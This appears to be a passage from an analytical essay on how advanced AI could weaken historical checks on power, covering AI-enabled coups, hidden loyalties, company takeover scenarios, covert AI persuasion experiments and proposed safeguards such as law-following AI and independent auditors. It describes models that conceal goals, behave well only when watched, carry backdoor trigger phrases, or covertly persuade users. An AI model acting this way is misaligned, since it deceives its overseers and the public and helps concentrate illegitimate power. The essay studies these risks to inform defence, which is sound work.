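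Support for experts also seems to depend on how well they have done lately. Pew found that 59 per cent of Americans who thought public health officials had handled COVID-19 well approved of expert rule, compared with 35 per cent of those who thought they had handled it badly. Experts who govern with the public's approval could therefore lose it quickly. No group in the table came to power by winning public approval itself, although DOGE could point to Trump's election.

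### Famous cases are a biased sample

Eight cases are too few to separate one cause from another. For example, people have blamed Technocracy Inc.'s failure on Scott's invented career, the New Deal and the movement's lack of a political theory, and Jańczuk adds its resemblance to fascism. That last explanation looks doubtful if Adair is right that membership peaked in 1938–40, when members were already saluting in grey suits, but we can't test whether the movement would have done better without the resemblance.

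The cases are also linked. Scott took much of his theory from Veblen, and Musk led DOGE while running an AI company. They differ in kind, since one is a profession, another a temporary government office and another a whole industry.

A more serious problem is that these groups are well known partly because something dramatic happened to them. Suppose governments hand a task to experts a hundred times. The experts do it reasonably well ninety times, and historians write books about the other ten, which ended in a crash, a trial or a scandal. Anyone who reads only those books will think that giving power to experts always ends badly.

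Central banks are the most obvious omission from the table. Bertsou and colleagues list the European Central Bank alongside the Chicago Boys as an example of technocracy, though hardly anyone would call its economists a movement. In many democracies, central bankers have kept great authority for decades under laws that define their powers. Including them would make sponsors look less free to withdraw their support and experts less likely to lose power. Central banks have had failures, but omitting them makes delegation to experts seem more dangerous than it usually is.

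Looking only at movements can also make technocracy seem less dangerous than it is. Putnam borrows the French political scientist Jean Meynaud's phrase "slipping sideways of power" to describe advisers gradually coming to make decisions that formally belong to someone else. Historians may never name such a change, so a list of famous movements is little guide to how often it has happened.

All seven older cases also date from a time when nobody could govern without many officials and soldiers. If AI reduces that need, none of these cases can show directly how well the old checks would work.

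## How advanced AI could weaken the old checks, and why some doubt it

Stalin's police could arrest engineers one at a time but not all at once, because the factories needed people to run them. Advanced AI could loosen this limit on rulers by doing the work of people who might refuse. Nobody has yet seized power in this way. The evidence that somebody could consists of arguments about future systems, some experiments on persuasion, and forecasts based largely on judgement.

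### Soldiers, officials and engineers

Anyone in power needs many people to obey, work and fight, and those people can refuse. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could end this dependence. They have in mind AI that outperforms the best human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. Such AI is far beyond what existed when they wrote. They describe three changes that would make a coup easier.

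One way advanced AI could weaken the old checks is by providing a workforce that is loyal to a single leader. Officials and officers have laws, consciences and careers to think about, so a leader has to earn and keep their loyalty. Developers could train an AI system simply to obey whoever heads the institution. This could happen without a plot. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robots during a crisis and has them follow both the law and the head of state, without deciding which takes priority if the two conflict. In another, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with an AI system and has it carry out any legal instruction, because managers think stricter ethical limits would hurt productivity.

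When a thousand soldiers receive an unlawful order, each can decide separately whether to obey, and their commander can't be sure how many will. A thousand copies of one AI model will probably all decide the same way. The whole force will refuse if the developers trained the model well, which is more than anyone could expect of human soldiers, but every copy may obey if they trained it badly.

An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an army or a ministry while working for someone else. Researchers have already built simple demonstrations of models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. In 2025 Davidson and his co-authors thought it would be very hard to give a leading model a hidden loyalty without anyone noticing, because of the technical work required. They expect it to become easier once AI systems can do that work themselves, and they think the head of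 an AI company would be best placed to order it. Detection methods should improve too, so it is unclear who would have the advantage.

The third change is that a few people might have exclusive access to the most powerful AI. If everyone had it, groups could use it to defend themselves against one another. But companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and they have good reasons to keep the most dangerous abilities private, as OpenAI did when it first limited Astra's strongest capabilities to trusted testers. Restricting access this way is meant to prevent misuse by outsiders, but it also gives insiders a greater advantage. Forethought expects executives and senior officials to be able to demand access that ordinary employees don't get.

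A group could seize power without controlling the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out. Officers in established democracies rarely attempt coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. But a few automated battalions could be designed without that loyalty.

The argument about loyal workforces seems the strongest of these, since the scenario requires no deception and leaders already prefer loyal staff. A mild version happened when DOGE cancelled humanities grants with the help of a chatbot instead of the agency's own staff. But DOGE had a president's backing. An AI company has no army or ministry to automate, so its leaders would have to rely on hidden loyalties or on capabilities nobody else had.

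### Competitors a few months behind

Rival bankers helped bring down the Pereires, and competition also limits what any one AI company can do today. In the essay *Could a company overpower nations?*, AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that this check could fail quickly. She grants that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. But if AI enormously speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months will represent much more progress.

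Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B, and research becomes ten times as fast for any company whose AI reaches a certain level. A makes thirty months' worth of ordinary progress in the three months before B reaches that level. B is still three months behind on the calendar, but at the old pace it would need two and a half years to get to where A is now.

This result depends on only A having the faster pace for three months. If B can buy access to A's model and use it for research, both companies speed up on the same day. A's lead then stays at three months of ordinary progress, and B reaches A's present level in about nine days. The speed-up might also be much smaller than tenfold, because researchers still have to wait for chips and for experiments to finish. Cotra says the outcome depends heavily on how fast AI improves in this period.

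In September 2026, Amodei gave this feedback as a reason for slowing down, so it may already have started. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, the LessWrong user rahulxyz (2026) quotes his warning and advises readers to ignore what AI companies say about risk, because they kept releasing stronger models after calling for restraint. But rahulxyz also believes the companies pursued self-improving AI as soon as they saw it was possible, so Amodei and this critic agree on the point that matters most for Cotra's argument.

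A technical lead does not guarantee power over other people. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and still could not get the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan, though the United States had few bombs and did not want to start another war. Cotra thinks a company with a vast workforce of superhuman AI could quickly develop weapons that threatened the American military. This seems the least certain step, because manufacturing thousands of weapons usually takes much longer than designing one, and factories are hard to hide.

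Cotra also describes a less violent way for a company to gain power. As criminals and foreign armies use more AI, police forces and militaries will need AI to defend against them. If one company's systems were far better than the rest, the government would have to depend on that company, and in Cotra's words we might have to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude". This resembles the ministry that can't cancel its contractor's system, except that the contractor would also supply the country's defences.

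Close competition would make that kind of dependence less likely, since a government could switch suppliers. Forethought thinks the risk of a coup is significantly higher with a single leading developer but still serious with several, because an executive or official could misuse a strong position inside any of them.

Competition can also make a company's refusal less effective, as when the Pentagon replaced Anthropic with OpenAI overnight. OpenAI said it had kept similar limits, but the government would still have had another supplier if OpenAI had asked for fewer.

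### Losing influence without a coup

People could lose their influence even if nobody tried to take it from them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people keep economies and governments working roughly in their interest both openly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and without trying, because economies and governments need their work. In the United States, for example, for more than a century workers have received about 60 per cent of national output as pay, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output.

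AI could weaken both kinds of influence through a series of ordinary decisions:

1. A company replaces some of its staff with AI because it is cheaper, and its competitors have to do the same or lose business.
2. Managers stop checking the AI's decisions closely, since careful human review is slow.
3. Less of the economy's income goes to workers, who then have less to spend, so businesses pay less attention to what they want.
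4. The government collects more of its taxes from AI profits and less from wages, which gives it less reason to keep citizens content or represented.
5. Companies that gain from these changes use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the changes harder to reverse.

This could happen without anyone wanting power over others, and people could be fairly comfortable at first. Kulveit and colleagues describe "relative disempowerment", in which people grow richer through investments or government payments but have less and less say over the economy. In a worse version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and many can no longer afford necessities.

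Retired people are a counterexample to the claim that influence depends on work. They supply little labour, yet politicians in many democracies court them because they vote. This suggests that a right to vote can protect people who aren't economically needed. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day and have their own reasons to defend pensions. No democracy has yet had to protect its citizens' interests when hardly any of them were needed, so the example is only limited evidence that the vote would protect people in that situation.

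Kulveit and colleagues think much of the lost influence might pass to AI systems themselves, while Hadshar is more concerned that it would pass to a small group of people. In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar (2025) points out that power is still fairly widely spread, since no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 per cent. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Hadshar discussed how this could change through deliberate power grabs or more gradually. A few people might gradually come to influence what information others see and what they believe, until those few were making the political decisions that matter in practice.

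Such a change would be hard to stop for the same reason the one-child policy was hard to correct. People who lose influence gradually may never see an obvious failure to protest against. The theory is also hard to test, because the early stages would look much like ordinary automation and could stop at any point.

### Persuading the public

None of the groups in the older cases won power by persuading the public to hand it over. Howard Scott had a national radio audience and wasted it. If AI systems were much more persuasive than Scott, their owners might win consent for almost anything, and elections would be a weaker check on their power.

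Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against several kinds of human persuader in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI system or a human trying to change their minds, or to a non-political chat for comparison. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. Afterwards they rated the proposal again.

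| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion (points) | How much further AI moved it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, and the researchers paid them to prepare for about eight hours. Some came back after studying how the AI would have handled their earlier conversations, but their results improved by only about one point, which could easily be chance.

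The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took around 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the experiments, persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones.

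In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased it by about 7 pence.

These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants from the policy experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

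*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

People in such experiments have agreed to sit through an argument, whereas most people who open a chatbot want help with something else. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied this more ordinary situation by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an unmodified chatbot, and a third had an unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

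Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The covert chatbot could argue only when its user brought up the subject, which may not have happened often. The open conversation's effect would probably also have partly faded, as happened in the earlier study. Even so, the small covert effect is evidence against the fear that a company could quietly turn its users into supporters.

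This isn't completely reassuring, because a company with hundreds of millions of users could decide a close vote by moving opinion one point. But it would have to keep doing so without employees or outside researchers noticing, and a shift in opinion on one economic policy is not the same as a shift in votes. Hackenburg and colleagues describe a danger that requires less secrecy. If all campaigns relied on the same few AI systems, their developers could influence politics by deciding which positions those systems would argue for.

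The economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI persuasion worked as well in real life as in studies, campaigns and intelligence agencies would already be using it with visible results, and he finds no evidence of them. Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks real-world influence may be harder to achieve than the experiments suggest. It is hard to tell what changed millions of people's minds, so the lack of visible results may partly reflect poor measurement. But the faded effects and the covert experiment also support these doubts. AI seems to reduce the need for public consent less than it might reduce the need for soldiers and officials, though someone who could replace soldiers might not need much consent anyway.

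### How fast institutions change

Tadepalli's question fits a broader argument that AI changes society more slowly than its test results suggest. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish inventing a method from building useful products with it and from getting organisations to change how they work. They expect the last step to take decades in many fields, as it did when factories switched to electricity. Hospitals, courts and armies are especially slow to change because their mistakes can kill or wrongly imprison people.

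If they are right, slow adoption would give legislators and journalists years to notice the conditions for a coup developing. Loyal AI soldiers are a danger only if an army has put large numbers of them into service, and a hidden loyalty is useful only inside an institution that has power. Slow adoption would offer less protection against a company that kept its best systems to itself, which would not need anyone else to adopt them. But the company would still need other people's factories to make weapons, and those might also change slowly.

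DOGE is an awkward case for this view, because one of its engineers wrote an AI tool for reviewing contracts on his second day. Government is slow largely because people insist on procedure, so a leader willing to bypass them can move much faster. The results were poor, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about whether AI can simply be added to an institution and work well. But a leader who mainly wanted obedience might accept poor results, at least for a while.

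Forethought expects military competition to speed up adoption and crises to weaken safeguards. This is plausible because governments at war have often accepted risks they would refuse in peacetime. The Manhattan Project built and used an atomic bomb within a few years, though many of its staff had never worked on anything like it. But replacing most of an army is a much larger change than adding one new weapon.

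### Getting past the government

The LessWrong user nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, estimates about a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. Routes that rely on an AI company's leaders alone account for about 8 percentage points of this. More than half of the 23 per cent comes from scenarios in which a president or other national leader takes part. In the two most likely of these, a dictatorship pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, or an elected leader joins forces with a top AI company.

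These figures assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who saw a 50 per cent chance that both happen would put the risk from these routes at about 11 or 12 per cent, with about 4 per cent from company leaders alone. The ranges are wide, and nonplus describes them as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model based on more detailed gut estimates. They are best read as one careful person's view of which routes are most likely.

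The figure for company leaders is fairly low because their own government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. History mostly supports this. The Soviet and Canadian governments both acted against technical groups they feared, though the Canadian government had little reason to. An AI company's data centres are large, stand on some government's territory and usually need its electricity grid. Police could enter one much more easily than engineers could defend it.

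This check depends on the government noticing in time. At the time of Forethought's analysis, companies did not have to tell the public what their internal models could do. American officials now know more, if VandeHei is right that the NSA examines unreleased models. But if a company went from a small lead to a very large one within three months, as in Cotra's scenario, officials would have little time to understand what had changed and agree on a response. They might also be relying on that company's AI for advice.

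A reader named Linch replied to Cotra that the government was much more likely to nationalise AI companies, fully or in part, than to let one overpower it. Nationalisation would end the danger from company leaders but give the head of government control over the most capable AI in the country. The government's power to stop a company is therefore a good check on the company, but protects the public only if courts, legislators and officials can still stop the government.

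Company leaders and heads of government also have good reasons to cooperate, since the company has the AI and a president has soldiers and a legal claim to command them. Pinochet similarly gave the Chicago Boys authority, and he could dismiss them after the crash because other economists could do their jobs. A president whose army depended on one company's AI would find it much harder to dismiss that company.

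## Safeguards, and the historical checks they would replace

Most proposals for preventing an AI-enabled coup try to adapt an old check so that it still works when a leader needs help from very few people. Few are law yet. The American laws in place at the end of 2026 require developers to disclose some risks but do little to stop anyone from using AI to seize power.

| Proposal | Old check it would replace | Who could enforce it |
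|---|---|---|
| AI that refuses illegal orders | Soldiers and officials who refuse them | Legislators, by withholding money |
| Sale of the models developers use internally | Rivals with comparable tools | A regulator able to inspect data centres |
| Several suppliers for armies and ministries | A choice of contractors | Legislators and purchasing officials |
| Independent evaluators | Rival experts who can check the figures | A regulator |
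| Protection for staff who report abuse | Staff who warn outsiders | Courts and attorneys general |
| AI for legislatures, courts and opposition parties | An opposition that can expose mistakes | Legislatures, through budgets and contracts |

### AI that refuses illegal orders

In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea, and several military commanders refused orders. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says their refusal probably prevented something worse. An army of AI systems might have obeyed the same orders.

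*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents, which can do computer work as a human expert would, should be loyal to their users only within the law. It calls agents without that limit "AI henchmen". If a president ordered human commandos to assassinate a rival, the commandos would have a legal duty to refuse and could go to prison for obeying, but nobody can imprison an AI agent. Suing the government afterwards is a weak substitute, because legal immunities often protect officials and the state.

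O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, sketch how the American government could adopt the idea:

1. Lawmakers give AI agents legal duties but no rights. At present only people and organisations can break the law, so telling an agent to obey it has no clear legal meaning.
2. They choose the laws that matter most, such as constitutional and criminal law.
3. Developers train agents to refuse to break those laws, whoever gives the order.
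4. Each agency has to show, by a test that Congress has specified, that its agents meet the standard before it uses them.
5. Congress makes this a condition of the money for buying and running them.

Cotra wants a similar rule requiring developers to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and to set up controls that stop a chief executive from secretly training a model to do otherwise. Someone outside the company would check that developers follow the rule.

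Some developers have already published rules of this kind. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, forbids the model to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. OpenAI's rules are less direct, but they prohibit using its models to undermine human autonomy or participation in civic life. The companies can rewrite these documents whenever they like. Anthropic's constitution also covers only its general-access models, and the company has others for specialised uses.

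A model could also pass every test and still fail when it mattered. It might behave well only while watched, or contain a backdoor, such as a secret phrase that switches off its limits. In a real coup, two people might each claim to be the lawful president, and the model would have to determine which one is. Some harmful conduct may be legal. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) gives the example of large numbers of agents learning to get around rules against market manipulation that lawmakers wrote with human traders in mind.

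A more basic problem is that the law itself can be unjust. Soviet courts convicted the engineers of the Industrial Party, and Pinochet's junta wrote its own laws after closing Congress. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, supporters of law-following AI reply that law comes from a few recognised sources and that courts can settle disputes about it, while no list of moral principles has that standing. This is a good reason to prefer law to a company's own ethics, at least in a democracy. A leader who has to change the law first also needs legislators or judges to cooperate, usually in public. But human officials sometimes delay carrying out orders that are legal but terrible, and a strictly law-following AI system wouldn't.

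### Selling what developers use themselves

Cotra also proposes requiring AI companies to sell any model they use internally. Critics and competitors could then buy a developer's best model, whereas Song Jian's critics had no computers to match the missile ministry's. The rule would also make a developer's small lead less likely to become a huge one.

The buyer might still be at a great disadvantage. Suppose a developer runs a million copies of a model for its own research and sells each rival enough computing time to run a thousand. The developer then has a workforce a thousand times as large as each rival's, even though they all use the same model. It could also set a price that hardly anyone can pay. A regulator would therefore have to look at prices and computing power as well as which models the company was running.

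No American law requires such sales. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, comes closest to dealing with internal models. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), it requires certain developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models before release, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state and report serious safety incidents. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that late amendments removed assessments of internally used models from public disclosure. Developers instead send confidential summaries to the state, which the bill exempts from public records requests. The amendments also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

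Confidential summaries could help state officials notice a dangerous lead. They do nothing for a competitor or an outside critic.

### Several suppliers for armies and ministries

The Pentagon could drop Anthropic overnight because OpenAI was ready to replace it. Forethought wants governments to preserve the ability to switch suppliers by buying AI for critical systems from several independent developers. If one developer had built a hidden loyalty into its models, the other developers' models could monitor them and would not help them act on it.

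One of Forethought's scenarios shows how relying on a single AI adviser could help a coup succeed even before robots replace soldiers. Most officers come to use the same adviser because it is better than the rest. A few plotters hack it and have it tell everyone at once that the army already supports a coup. Coups often succeed by looking as if they have already won, so loyal officers may give up. If half the officers had used another company's adviser, the conflicting reports would have given them a reason to call each other.

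Several suppliers could still share a weakness if they all used one developer's AI to design their products. Having several suppliers also wouldn't help against a commander who controlled everything the army had bought. Forethought therefore suggests putting small groups of autonomous weapons under different officers, or requiring several people to approve what large groups do, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders. It also wants an off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI working properly.

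In the United States, a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and the department could rescind it at any time. Congress has to pass defence and intelligence bills every year, and could use them to put firmer rules into law. The main obstacle may be that an army will not want to give half its units a worse AI if it believes one supplier's is much better.

### Evaluators who can contradict a developer

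General Groves could dismiss the atomic scientists' forecasts because he had evidence they were not allowed to see. Outside evaluators of AI will have the same problem unless they get deep access. Forethought cites an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. Teams with the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed.

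Forethought wants auditors to see training data, code and the model's internal workings. It also suggests that developers take a digital fingerprint of each model immediately after training and store copies of the fingerprint in several places. If someone altered the model later, it would no longer match the stored fingerprint. Fingerprinting would not reveal a loyalty that someone had put in during training, so auditors would still need the training data.

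The six companies that signed September's White House commitment have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They also set a target of 31 January for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

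Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act will legally require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. This is weaker than requiring outside evaluation. But a new state office will oversee the law and can write further rules, and the state's attorney general can enforce parts of it, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*.

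Developers that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. Signing is voluntary, but it is a way to show compliance with the EU's binding AI Act. Signatories must assess four risks in particular, which are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, but do not include a coup by the people in charge of the AI.

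The weak point in most of these arrangements is that the developer chooses and pays the evaluator, who may want another contract. GAO could expose DOGE's inflated savings partly because it worked for Congress and DOGE could not dismiss it. Evaluators would have similar independence if a regulator chose them and billed the developers.

### Staff who report abuse

SB 53 protects employees responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes the law overall but welcomes its secure channel for raising concerns, its protection of internal reporting and its requirement that workplaces display employees' rights.

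The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* reports that late amendments removed protection for contractors, whom AI companies often use to test models for dangerous behaviour. The law's definition of catastrophe also fits a power grab poorly, since it covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An engineer who discovered that the chief executive had ordered a hidden loyalty built into a model might struggle to show either risk, and Forethought points out that inserting such a loyalty may not be illegal in itself.

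Forethought also proposes letting whistleblowers in national security agencies take their concerns to Congress. It suggests that AI researchers form a coalition, inspired by the atomic scientists' federation, whose members would each pledge to refuse certain work. For now, researchers are scarce and expensive, so companies would have to take such a pledge seriously. They would have much less reason to do so once AI could do the researchers' jobs. Companies would then also have fewer human engineers who could discover and report a plot.

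AI systems might do some of this work by alerting independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. But a senior executive may be able to switch the alerts off, and recipients would learn to ignore them if there were too many false alarms.

### Legislatures, courts and opposition parties

Under Pinochet, Chile's opposition economists had no Congress in which to question ministers about the banks. A modern legislature could still be ineffective if the government had far better AI than it did. Forethought recommends that auditors, regulators and legislators get the same level of access to AI as the head of state and the developer's executives. For AI that is very good at political strategy, it would extend this access to representatives of all parties, so that the governing party could not keep the AI's campaign advice to itself.

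Access to a model won't help legislators and judges much if they don't know how to use it. Forethought proposes training, specialised tools and technical fellowships, and would revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995.

Legislators and judges would also need to know what the government was doing. The first 27 documents in the humanities grants case did not mention ChatGPT, so an AI system reading them could not have found it. Forethought wants agencies to log their use of AI, preserve the logs as federal records and have software flag suspicious activity to courts or congressional committees. Developers can't easily monitor this themselves, because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data.

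Forethought is optimistic that AI will be easier to audit than people, since AI systems write out much of their reasoning. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan are more worried, and imagine AI tax inspectors that single out a president's opponents without leaving any record of a decision to do so. Both could be right, because a log shows what a system did but may not show why. Investigators could still compare how often the inspectors chose members of each party, but they would need the logs, and a legislature that the president's allies control might never ask for them.

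### State control or wide access?

These safeguards conflict with one another. Stronger state control limits AI companies but gives more power to the head of government. Giving more people access to AI capabilities limits both the companies and the head of government, but it also helps criminals, terrorists and hostile states.

The best case for state control is that someone has to be able to stop a company, and only a government has the police and the legal authority to do it. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Cotra also points out that companies in a close race have less time to make their models safe. A single government-backed project could slow down without losing to a domestic rival, and it might protect its models better against theft. The Atomic Energy Act put a dangerous technology entirely under government control, and no president has used nuclear weapons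 to take over the country.

That precedent is weaker than it looks, because an atomic bomb is almost useless for running a police state, whereas AI could read citizens' messages, choose whom to prosecute and replace officials who objected. Forethought warns that a single national AI project would also leave nobody outside it with enough expertise to check its models for hidden loyalties.

The best argument for wide access is that misuse by one criminal group usually does limited damage, and its victims can recover and improve their defences. A government or company that is the only one with superhuman AI, however, might never have to give it up. The history in earlier sections supports this worry about governments in particular, since Stalin and Pinochet did far more harm than any group of experts acting alone.

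But the harm from some misuse is not limited. A terrorist group with a model that could design a pandemic virus might kill millions of people before anyone had a vaccine, and giving everyone else the same model would not save them. *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks too.

Forethought tries to get around the choice by treating capabilities differently:

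- Several government bodies would oversee AI that can develop weapons, and few people would have access to it.
- People who secure critical systems would get hacking tools first, and others would get them later.
- A developer's employees and outside auditors would share its AI for AI research, so that executives could not use it alone.
- AI for strategy would normally go to the public.

This is more convincing than either extreme, because it is often worst for only one person to have a dangerous capability. It will be hard to apply to general-purpose models, since the same model may be able to plan an election campaign and hack a power station. Developers would have to block one ability while selling the other, and users often find ways around such blocks.

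Someone would also have to decide who counts as trustworthy. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 told officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get them. Developers and officials choose those partners together, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the government tests models' hacking abilities through a classified process, and the order rules out using it to create compulsory licences.

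Senate negotiators have considered going further, with a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The power to block models could prevent a catastrophe, but the government could also have used it against Anthropic during the company's dispute with the Pentagon. A court might have stopped that too, if its judges had been able to see and understand the classified evidence.
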